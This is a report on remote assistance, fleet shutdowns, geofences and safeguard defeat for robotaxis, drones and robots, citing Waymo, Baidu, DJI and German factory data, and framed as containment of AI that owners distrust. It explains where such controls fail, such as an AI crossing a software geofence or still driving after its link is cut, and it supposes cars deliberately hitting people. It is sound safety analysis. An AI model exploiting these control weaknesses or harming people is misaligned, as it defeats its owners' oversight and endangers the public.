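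The veto doesn't always stop bad advice either. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

### How delay affects a remote driver

A remote driver sees the road after a short delay, and the driver's commands take more time to reach the car. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how command delay affects driving in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*. Ten volunteers used a joystick to steer a simulated robot along a set route as quickly and accurately as they could. The experimenters delayed the joystick commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100, and recorded the robot's average speed and how far it strayed from the route.

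Speed and steering accuracy both first got significantly worse at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The volunteers slowed down to keep control but still steered less accurately. Beyond 400 milliseconds, they did not slow down much further. Recordings of their brain activity showed signs of extra mental effort at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds. Leaving aside differences between the volunteers, delay accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in speed and four-fifths of the variation in accuracy.

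The sample was small and young (the average age was 23), and nobody could get hurt in the simulation, so the threshold is only a rough guide. But it is consistent with a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, which Markey's office cites as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

Companies report delays for real vehicles in one direction, so comparing them with these results requires some care. The volunteers saw the robot on screen almost immediately, so the comparable figure for a car is the time for video to reach the operator plus the time for a command to return. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. If the delay is the same in both directions, the round trips take 300 and 500 milliseconds. Another developer, Motional, reported 300 milliseconds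 from car to operator and 80 back, for a total of 380.

Links with a 500-millisecond delay would be poor for driving at speed, because a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 7 metres in that time. At Tesla's limit of 16 kilometres an hour it covers 2.2 metres, which is a good reason for the limit, although Tesla did not disclose the delay on its own link.

Remote assistance can work with much longer delays because the AI keeps handling the traffic. Waymo's letter to Markey says that an answer takes seconds on average, including the assistant's time to look at the scene, and that the car usually resolves its question before the answer arrives. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that no research or federal standard has established a safe delay for this kind of support. It also emphasizes differences of about 100 milliseconds between companies. For advice, these differences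 probably matter less than how long a car waits for a free assistant.

### How many machines one person can serve

A teleoperator can safely drive only one car at a time, but an assistant who answers occasional questions can serve many, which makes large fleets affordable. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

A ratio like this works only while few cars need help. Suppose each car sends two requests an hour and each takes 30 seconds to answer. An assistant's 43 cars then create 43 minutes of work an hour, which leaves 17 minutes spare. If something unusual makes the same cars send six requests an hour, they create 129 minutes of work, and the assistant is 69 minutes behind after one hour. The waiting time keeps growing until the requests slow down or more assistants join.

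Nobody outside the companies can check how much spare capacity they have, because all seven refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles request help. Hiring enough people for the busiest hour of the year would be expensive, and most of them would have little to do on other days. Waymo runs remote support from four sites and can reassign work if one fails, but this doesn't help much when demand exceeds the capacity of all four.

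### What a machine does when it loses its link

Designers choose in advance what a machine should do when its link fails. There are four common choices.

- Hold: a robot arm keeps its pose, or a drone hovers. This is suitable for a short interruption, but a hovering drone soon drains its battery.
- Return: a drone flies back to its starting point. It needs to know its position and have a clear route.
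- Pull over: a car drives to the kerb or the hard shoulder. It needs working sensors, a planner and somewhere to park.
- Stop: the machine brakes where it is. This demands least of the machine, but may leave it in a traffic lane or across a junction.

Robotaxi companies generally aim to have their cars pull over when remote support fails. Waymo says its cars can drive on safely to a suitable place if they lose contact with its staff, and Aurora's trucks are meant to leave the freeway if nobody answers. The industry calls the result a minimal risk condition.

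People disagree about which stops should count as a safe result. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues for a minimum standard. He thinks a car arguably doesn't qualify as level 4, the industry's grade for cars that can reach safety without a person, if it waits for help by simply pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not. His point is strong because a company could otherwise count almost any stop as safe.

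Pulling over has the same drawback for containment as a humanoid kneeling under its own AI's control. If an owner cuts the link to a car they distrust, the car loses its human support, but its AI is still driving.

Remote support can also fail when the link works but nobody answers. A watchdog timer on the connection would not trip, because messages still arrive. Designers therefore need a second time limit for unanswered questions, and an action to take when it runs out, such as clearing the junction and parking.

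### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But under a rule from the company's early deployment, cars sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. The blackout caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog, and some cars stayed where they were until someone answered.

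Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Just over 800 cars entered that area between noon and 11 p.m., so some stalled more than once. The count covers stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*), so the stoppages lasted at least 53 hours in total, and probably much longer.

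SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars also directly hindered the emergency services. Cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

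Axios' early report *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* said experts suspected that a loss of mobile phone service had cut the cars off from their assistants, but Waymo's account describes a queue instead. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving safety, told Fortune that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

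A shortage of staff may not be the whole explanation. Even if all 7,000 crossings had happened within five hours and each had required a 30-second answer, the work would have occupied only about 12 people. Waymo's roughly 70 assistants also serve other cities, and the requests may have been much more concentrated than this, but other causes probably contributed. Waymo sends each request only to an assistant with the right certification, so many assistants on duty may not have been eligible. Smith suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly can make delays spiral. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, and answering a blocked car's question would not have freed it. Waymo declined to tell the city its ratio of remote staff to cars or how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic.

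Waymo suspended service that evening. By then, the mayor had called its chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the road. Company representatives said Waymo had not suspended service earlier because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Waymo had the cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

Waymo has since changed how its cars respond to a blackout. It can now alert its whole fleet to a regional outage, so that cars can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights without requesting remote help. It has also given its emergency hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

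The first change is reasonable for traffic lights, since the cars had already shown that they could cross thousands of dark junctions, but it sets a less reassuring precedent for containment. Asking for confirmation let a person check the AI's plan before it acted, and when there were more requests than people could handle, the remedy was to ask less often. Any scheme that relies on human approval can run into the same problem. Zhu and colleagues, for example, tested robot tasks that needed ten or more safety checks each, far too many for one person to approve across a large fleet.

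### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, failed more suddenly. On the evening of 31 March 2026, its cars stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan and could not move. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who said at least 100 cars were involved. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that a few waited nearly two hours. Police recorded no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stationary cars.

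Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. Customer service did not answer his calls. After about 30 minutes, an automated voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. His journey took almost two hours instead of 20 minutes.

For other passengers, getting help through the emergency button seems to have depended partly on luck. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that the system repeatedly cut off one passenger's emergency calls, and that this passenger phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Another got through within seconds, and the agent let him end the trip and leave.

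The cause is still unclear. Police called it a "system failure", a term that covers many possible faults. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thought that communication between the cars and Baidu's central system had probably broken down, because so many cars stopped at once. Lu's account gives this some support. His car pulled off the main carriageway once the emergency system responded, so it could evidently still drive. But a faulty software update or a mistaken command from a server could also stop many cars together. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states that the cars lost contact with the cloud and stopped as a precaution, but gives no source.

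Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish the findings of an investigation into the failure of Baidu's robotaxis. In July, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) found in September that Baidu still had not explained the failure or what it had changed. Without an official finding, other operators can't tell whether their own fleets have the same weakness.

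In April, China stopped issuing new permits for self-driving vehicles after an outage at Baidu. Companies could not enlarge their fleets, start pilot projects or enter new cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports that it was at least the second such pause to follow an incident at Baidu.

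That pause is now ending. Regulators completed an industry-wide safety review in late June, and by late July some cities were gradually issuing permits again. One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan by early August, about four months after the failure, mostly on quieter suburban roads. In one of the reopened districts, users could order a car but waited a long time without getting one.

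A mandatory national standard may deal with the problem more directly. Its drafters finished the text for approval in June, and 凤凰网 reports that it would require a car's onboard system to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance. If Zhu's explanation is right, this requirement is the correct remedy for Wuhan. It would also make the cars less dependent on the link, so an owner would have less control over them by cutting it.

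### Stopping a whole fleet

Stopping is usually the safe choice for a single car, even in an awkward place, because other drivers can go around it and a recovery crew can fetch it. It becomes hazardous when hundreds of cars stop at once.

Independent faults rarely stall many cars at once. If each of 1,000 cars stalled for ten minutes once a month, at random times, an average of about 0.2 cars would be stalled at a time. A shared cause, such as a failed server or a blackout, can stall all 1,000 together. If 20 crews each needed 30 minutes per car, clearing them would take 25 hours. Koopman asked what would have happened if San Francisco had had an earthquake instead of a blackout, when ambulances would need the same roads.

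Central control's biggest advantage is therefore also a hazard, because one change on a server can block an AI model across a fleet. Owners need a plan for where each machine will go before they block a model. In an orderly shutdown, the operator would first refuse new trips, then direct the cars to park in suitable places. It would immediately brake only the cars that were behaving dangerously, and would keep enough staff and recovery crews for those that failed to park.

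But an orderly shutdown leaves the AI driving for longer. If each of 1,000 cars takes three minutes to park, the AI drives for another 50 hours in total. That is acceptable if the owner has found a fault that appears only in snow, but if the cars have begun to hit people deliberately, the owner should stop them immediately and accept blocked roads. Most real cases will be less clear, and the owner may have only a few minutes to decide.

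An intruder can also use a remote route that many robots share to seize many of them. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a flaw that made this possible in several Unitree models.

### California's rules for remote staff

California adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026. The rules set licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. They must also report system failures and immobilised vehicles. Some provisions took effect immediately, and others are being phased in.

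The 30-second rule addresses one of San Francisco's worst problems, a 53-minute wait on hold. But the person who answers also needs the authority and the tools to clear the car, and the department's summary lists no deadline for clearing it and no minimum number of remote staff per vehicle.

The department can now also limit the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it, and this power could matter more. It could cap the fleet at the number of cars that the company's staff could support, and its crews could recover, during a citywide blackout.

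## Can a geofence keep a machine out of a place?

A geofence works fairly well for fixed places and poorly for places that change from day to day. A robotaxi can avoid every freeway in California because the freeways are already on its map. But if a road crew closed a lane an hour ago, the closure may not be on the map yet, and the car would have to recognise the cones.

### Position, map, rule and obedience

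A geofence has four parts, and all of them have to work.

1. Position: the machine estimates where it is. Drones rely mainly on satellite signals, which are usually accurate to within a few metres under an open sky and less accurate between tall buildings. Robotaxis also compare what their sensors detect with a detailed map, which can reduce the error to centimetres.
2. Map: a database holds the boundary, usually as a list of corner points. A boundary for drones may also have a height, and a temporary one has a start and an end.
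3. Rule: software tests whether the machine, or the route it plans to take, is inside the boundary. One common method is to draw an imaginary straight line from the machine's position to somewhere far away and count how often it crosses the boundary. An odd number means that the machine is inside. The rule also sets the response, such as taking another road, hovering at the edge or showing the pilot a warning.
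4. Obedience: the software that steers the machine carries out the response.

An error in any one of these breaks the boundary. If a forbidden freeway runs 20 metres from an ordinary road, a car whose position estimate is off by 20 metres can be on the freeway while its software places it on the ordinary road. An attacker who sends false satellite signals can shift a drone's position estimate by kilometres.

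A geofence can fail when the roads have changed but its map hasn't been updated. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 rules for self-driving vehicles, requires companies to certify that they have a process for updating their maps continually, but no process can add a closure that nobody has reported. A rule against entering an area can also fail because another rule takes priority, for example if the software treats a forbidden lane as the best way around an obstacle. The steering software may also fail to follow the rule because it has a bug or because someone has changed it.

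For an owner who distrusts the AI, obedience is the weakest of the four parts. If one computer runs the AI, stores the map and steers, the AI could cross the boundary without tampering with any hardware. A stronger design puts the geofence in a separate device, with its own satellite receiver and copy of the map, that can trigger a stop the AI can't override. The device still needs genuine satellite signals and a current map, and a sudden stop is itself hazardous for a drone in flight.

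### The distance a car needs before the line

The software also has to act well before the machine reaches the boundary. The stopping-distance formula for robot arms applies to cars too. A car at 29 metres a second (about 104 kilometres an hour) with a delay of 0.5 seconds travels 14.5 metres before its brakes take effect. It then needs another 105 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, for a total of about 120 metres. If its position estimate could be off by 5 metres, the software has to start braking at least 125 metres before the line.

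A freeway lane is a bad place to stop, so a car that must stay out of the next stretch should leave at an exit. If the exits are 2 kilometres apart, the car may need more than a minute's warning of the boundary, which a stored map can easily provide.

Sensors often can't detect a boundary early enough for a car to stop before it. If the car recognises a row of cones only 60 metres away, it is still travelling at 22 metres a second when it reaches them. Even if it brakes much harder, at 7 metres per second squared, it reaches them at about 14 metres a second, or 51 kilometres an hour.

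### DJI's no-fly zones

The best-known geofence for drones limited human pilots rather than an AI. DJI, the Chinese company that leads the world market for small drones, introduced it around airports in 2013. After a drone came down in the grounds of the White House, the company restricted further areas in 2015 and again in 2016. According to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*, a drone would not take off inside a restricted zone, and one that flew close to the edge slowed down automatically and then hovered.

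On 13 January 2025, a DJI software update replaced these limits in the United States with warnings (Moore, *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*). Pilots now get an alert when they approach a restricted area, and they can dismiss it and fly on.

DJI's main reason was that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for following the rules. The company had introduced the zones voluntarily, when drones were new and there were few regulations. It also cited Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone and helps the authorities find pilots who break the rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, told Popular Science that it does not require manufacturers to use geofencing.

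Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, disagreed. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reports that he said there was substantial evidence that automatic geofencing had made aviation safer. He worried most about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Engadget adds that owners can switch off Remote ID on drones weighing less than 250 grams, so the replacement is even weaker for these drones.

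Schulman is more persuasive on accidents. Remote ID helps investigators after a flight, whereas an automatic limit stops a careless pilot before anything happens. DJI is right that the law puts the duty on the pilot, but this doesn't make pilots better informed. It is unclear how many dangerous flights the zones prevented.

The timing drew attention because, ten days earlier, the US Department of Commerce had published a notice that could lead to a ban on DJI's drones. Some people suspected retaliation, which DJI denied. The change also came only days after a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft during the Los Angeles wildfires, damaging the plane's wing and grounding it.

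Moore, who writes for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), doubts that geofencing would have prevented the collision. The aircraft appears to have stayed outside the temporary flight restrictions around the two main fires, so a drone kept out of the restricted areas could still have hit it. But FBI officials told CBS News that the drone seemed to have violated flight restrictions.

If Moore is right, nobody had drawn a boundary where the aircraft was flying, but if the FBI is right, the drone crossed one. DJI's automatic limits were still in force at the time, so the later change to warnings can't have caused the collision, but the limits didn't prevent it.

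DJI's decision also shows that the manufacturer controls a software boundary. One update replaced a limit with a warning on drones throughout the country, but no update can remove a bolt or a fence. An AI flying the drone could dismiss the warning as easily as a person can.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

California makes geofencing part of a robotaxi company's permit. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires the company to name the conditions in which its cars will operate, known as the operational design domain, and to certify that it has designed the cars to be incapable of driving themselves outside those conditions. The limits can exclude particular places or types of road. In November 2025, the DMV enlarged the area of Northern California that Waymo may serve, which is shown on a map on the California Public Utilities Commission's website.

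Waymo began offering the public freeway rides that same month. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, describes 13 cases of its cars entering freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

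Waymo identified two causes, which may have occurred together in some cases. One was that the software did not recognise the construction zone, which is a failure of the map and the sensors. The Phoenix crews had planned their closures in advance, so a more current map could have included them. The other was that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, which is a failure of the rule for staying out of the zone.

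Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix cases and again on 19 May. It then recalled 3,871 vehicles, all of which could drive on freeways without a person inside. NHTSA's letter of 17 June, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), describes the restriction as the interim measure while Waymo developed a remedy.

Waymo's remedy was new software that recognized construction zones better, gave them a higher priority and slowed a car down when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information on planned closures and let its remote assistants do more if a car entered a zone. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every car that could operate without a driver had the new software.

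On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes a department spokesperson who called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment. The 2026 rules allow the department to impose such restrictions immediately.

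Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets, which the order did not cover. Safety problems had already halted its California freeway rides once before in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the order will stay in place until the company shows it has corrected the problem. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) adds that Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. In the meantime, Waymo plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car.

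The new software may have helped. Incursions happened on three days in the five weeks to 18 May, but the department's statement lists only one such day in the 19 weeks after freeway driving resumed. These numbers are too small to prove much, and there may have been other cases. A bigger worry is that on three occasions, several cars made the same mistake on the same day. The cars run the same software, so a closure that confuses one is likely to confuse the next.

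### A fixed exclusion and a moving closure

The state's order replaced a boundary that the cars had to recognise with one that they can look up.

| | Keeping off all freeways | Avoiding a closed lane |
|---|---|---|
| Where the boundary is | In the same place for years | Wherever the road crew is working |
| How the car learns of it | From its stored map | From signs and cones, or from a notice of planned work |
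| Likely error | Wrong position, or a new road missing from the map | Missing the signs, or giving another goal priority |
| Cost | Every freeway trip | A short detour |

An engineer can keep a car off freeways by removing every freeway segment from the road network it uses to plan routes. The planner then can't include a freeway in a route, so the limit doesn't depend on judgments made while driving. The limit is also easy to check afterwards, because a single recorded position on a freeway reveals a violation.

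A closure may appear overnight and move forward as the work progresses. The car has to detect it, work out which lanes it covers and find a way around while driving at freeway speed. Road agencies could help by sending robotaxi companies the exact details of closures before work starts, but crews don't always follow the plan, and emergency repairs aren't planned in advance.

The freeway ban is a good control for a car that makes mistakes, but it does much less to contain an AI that its owners distrust. Waymo has to load the restriction into its own software, and the cars are still physically able to enter a freeway. Waymo has a strong incentive to comply because it could lose its permit, but the AI doesn't share that incentive.

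Despite these incidents, the cars' general record is good. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. The advantage seems to vary by place. Research that Axios covered in August found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco.

These figures don't make the ban unreasonable. The count of 270 million miles stops in June, when public freeway rides were less than a year old, so most of those miles were probably on ordinary streets. An average over all roads is also a poor measure of the risk in a rare situation where people work on foot a few metres from fast cars. But if the ban leads people to take the same freeway trips with human drivers, some of those trips may be less safe. A ban limited to stretches with roadworks would avoid this, but it would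 need the up-to-date map of closures that was missing.

### Emergency geofences and the two-minute limit

Since 1 July 2026, California's emergency officials have been able to create a temporary geofence for robotaxis under AB 1777, a 2024 law (text on FindLaw).

1. Registration: an agency tells a robotaxi company that it wants to send emergency messages. The company has 30 business days to supply the necessary information.
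2. Message: a dispatcher, police officer or other first responder identifies an area, for example by a street address or coordinates, and says how long cars must stay away.
3. Direction: within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
4. Extension: an official can lengthen the period if the emergency continues.

The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure. An earlier draft of the California DMV's rules defined the avoidance area more strictly, but the department changed the definition after commenters objected that it went beyond the law, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. In its public summary, which is firmer, the department says that cars already inside must leave, no others may enter, and violations can lead it to restrict or suspend a company's permit, depending on the circumstances.

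A robotaxi travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 1.3 kilometres in the two minutes allowed, so one that is several streets away when the message arrives can enter the area before the company has to tell it not to. A car in the middle of a zone 1 kilometre wide must then travel at least 500 metres to get out, which adds 100 seconds at an average of 5 metres a second in city traffic. The power is therefore better suited to a fire that will burn for hours than to an ambulance that needs the street immediately.

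An order to leave also assumes that the cars can move. On 4 July 2026, three days after the law took effect, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks show in San Francisco's Presidio. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed towing. Cars that were boxed in, and later out of power, could not have followed an order to leave. An order to keep away, sent before the show ended, might have prevented much of the problem.

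An order to leave has another drawback if officials distrust the AI, because the AI has to drive the car out. For that case, the law separately requires the company's remote staff to be able to immobilise a car, move it as an official directs or let an official move it. All of these measures depend on the company, so they work only if it still has a connection to the car and answers promptly, which it did not always do during the San Francisco blackout.

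There is no good public evidence that officials have used the emergency power. Live in the Future's *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis* (2026) states that nobody had sent a message by late July. The article is weak evidence because it names neither an author nor a source for the claim, and it wrongly describes the two minutes as a deadline to clear the area. If no messages were sent in the first month, slow registration could be the reason. Assemblymember Ting's office (2024), which wrote the bill, calls the geofencing "opt-in", and if an agency had registered on 1 July, a company could have taken until mid-August to supply what the agency needed.

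Cities have used geofences for planned events, which is easier because engineers can load the boundary into a stored map days in advance and check it before the crowds arrive. In October 2026, San Francisco restricted Waymo and its competitor Zoox during Fleet Week, a naval festival with an air show. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that the boundary covered the entire Presidio and large parts of the Marina District and the Embarcadero, and that officials cited lessons from 4 July. It was the first geofence for Fleet Week, but the city had already used them for other large events, such as the Outside Lands music festival. The limits followed named streets. For example, Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, reports that Waymo could not pick up or drop off passengers north of Lombard Street in the Marina.

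California has since added a time limit for emergencies that applies to the cars themselves. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the state will penalise a company if its vehicles obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The rule gives companies a financial reason to keep enough recovery crews on hand, although 30 minutes is a long delay in a fire.

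## Why do people remove these controls or hesitate to use them?

People remove safety controls mainly because the controls slow down or block part of their work. They hesitate to use a stop because stopping is costly and, in experiments with talking robots, apparently because they sympathize with the robot. Manufacturers can remove controls too, as DJI did when it replaced its no-fly limits with warnings. Most of the evidence comes from factories, where accident insurers have studied the defeating of guards and interlocks for two decades.

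### How often people defeat safeguards

The best-known figure is that people had defeated about 37% of protective devices, at least temporarily. It comes from a study by HVBG, a federation of German accident insurers that later became part of the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV). *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) describes the study's two questionnaires, one for about 1,000 safety experts and one for about 200 individual machines. DGUV's research institute, IFA, still calls the study the only systematic one on the subject.

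Later accounts disagree about what the 37% refers to. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012) applies it to protective devices on machinery in general, other accounts restrict it to metalworking, and some count machines instead of devices. The figure counts devices, because respondents to the original questionnaire, which DGUV publishes, estimated what percentage of the protective devices on machines were permanently defeated and what percentage were temporarily defeated. It applies to metalworking, because the 940 respondents worked in metalworking firms or supervised them. About 65% of them were insurers' inspectors or company safety specialists.

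The percentage of machines with at least one defeated device can be much higher than the percentage of devices that are defeated. If every machine had three devices, and each device had an independent 37% chance of being defeated, 75% of machines would have at least one defeated device.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals, that did cover machines.

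| | 2006 study | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| What respondents estimated | Share of protective devices | Share of machines |
| Sectors | Metalworking | All |
| Permanently defeated | 14.1% | 10.0% |
| Temporarily defeated | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| Total | 36.8% | 27.2% |

The later survey found a total of 29.6% for wood and metal firms, according to the German original, DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*. The English translation prints 39.6%, probably a misprint. Defeating may well have become less common, since the later figure is lower even though it counts machines rather than devices, which would normally give a higher percentage. Of the respondents, 57% thought that defeating had declined over the previous ten years, and 19% thought that it had increased.

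Both totals are averages of opinions, and nobody counted the devices. In 2006 the opinions varied widely, with standard deviations about as large as the averages. Company safety specialists put the total at 32% and insurers' inspectors at 38%. The specialists know their machines better, but they have more reason to understate the problem.

Inspectors filled in the second questionnaire when they came across a defeated device, and only 5 of the 202 machines were robots or robot installations. Nobody recorded how many robots the firms had, so the low count doesn't show that people leave robot safeguards alone.

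Defeating has serious consequences. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) cites an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal.

### The reasons operators give

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) commissioned a study of why people defeat interlocks on computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal behind a guard. *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* lists four common occasions: setting up the machine, checking a new program by watching it run, clearing away metal chips, and removing rough edges from a part. In each case, someone wants to see or reach the area behind the guard. Managers, supervisors and operators all regarded defeating interlocks as normal. The study was small, and HSE warns that its results may not hold for the whole industry.

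HSE sorts the influences on operators into predisposing, enabling and reinforcing ones, which are roughly what people believe beforehand, what makes the act possible, and what they experience afterwards. The German study has numbers that fit each group.

Operators believed the danger was small. According to DGUV, they rated the hazard from the defeated device at 2.5 on a six-point scale, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. More than 80% of operators did not feel unsafe at the machine. Experience encourages this belief, because most people who take the risk are not hurt. Suppose one entry in 20,000 through a defeated gate causes an injury, and operators go through 20 times a day for 220 days a year. About 80% of them would finish the year unhurt and more confident than before.

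Defeating a device was also easy, taking about 12 minutes on average. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown people how to do it.

After defeating a device, operators mostly experienced benefits. The 940 respondents explained in their own words why people defeat devices, and 43% of their reasons concerned time, such as faster work or pressure to produce more. Firms tolerated the practice in almost 60% of the 202 cases and expected it of operators in 14%. In 69% of cases, people finished the awkward task but did not restore the device before the machine went back to automatic operation.

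Machine design, as well as impatience, leads people to defeat protective devices. On roughly 30 to 40% of the machines where people had defeated a device to run the machine automatically or set it up, the manufacturer had provided no safe way to do the job. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) likewise attributes most cases to a protective design that doesn't suit the work.

Managers seem to have a large influence on whether safeguards are defeated. In the later survey, respondents who knew of a superior tolerating a defeated safeguard estimated that 33% of their machines were affected, compared with 23% where superiors did not tolerate it. They were also about twice as likely to report an accident caused by defeating (37% against 18%). Part of this link may exist because managers are more likely to find out about defeating where it is common.

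AI-driven robots could increase the temptation to bypass interlocks, because they still fail often and someone has to clear up after them. Google's latest robotics model packed car parts successfully 96% of the time in trials. A robot with that success rate and 60 tasks an hour would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. If each failure meant opening the gate and spending 90 seconds on a restart, the interlock would add about 29 minutes of downtime per shift. With a 30% success rate, the robot would spend most of the day waiting to be restarted. People testing a new model also want to stand close and watch, much as machinists do when they test a new program.

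### Scoring the incentive and designing it out

According to German safety researchers, a designer can assess the incentive to defeat a device before anyone has used the machine. The 2006 questionnaire already covered the main factors in such an assessment. It asked how strongly each defeated device restricted the view of the work, muffled its sound, slowed it down, interrupted it, required extra force or made people walk further, among other things. Respondents answered on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very strongly". For these devices, restricted view had the highest average, at 2.6, while slower work averaged 2.0.

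The scoring method that grew out of this work uses similar questions to assess a design. ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, includes a version of the method.

1. Tasks: the designer lists everything people will do with the machine, including cleaning, clearing jams and testing.
2. Feasibility: for each task, the designer checks whether the machine has an operating mode that permits it, and whether a person can do it with the safeguard working.
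3. Benefit: the designer rates how much faster, easier or more visible the task would be without the safeguard.
4. Redesign: if a task is impossible with the safeguard working, or the benefit of defeating it is large, the designer changes the machine and repeats the assessment.

If people cannot do a task with the guard in place, somebody will defeat the guard to do it, so such a task matters more than any total score. The ratings are only judgements, and a designer who wants to finish has a reason to make them low. Operators would be better judges, but in more than half of the 2006 cases the firm had not considered the wishes of operators or maintenance staff when it bought the machine. DGUV also publishes a checklist that manufacturers can use to test their own designs.

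Most remedies make the safe way of working less annoying. A robot cell can have a slow mode for work inside the fence, controlled with an enabling switch. For machine tools, *Report why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* suggests guards that resist damage, so that people can still see through them, and video cameras that show the cutting process. In the robot example above, a restart that took 15 seconds instead of 90 would cut the lost time from 29 minutes a shift to 5. That would probably protect the interlock better than a switch that is harder to defeat, because people would still have the same reason to defeat the harder switch.

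People also defeat safeguards less often when they don't get in the way. In the later survey, 45% of respondents reported that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as interlocked gates, but only 15% reported this for devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats. Anyone who wants to contain an AI therefore faces a tradeoff, because a light barrier is less of a nuisance than a gate but can't physically hold a robot in or stop a part that the robot throws.

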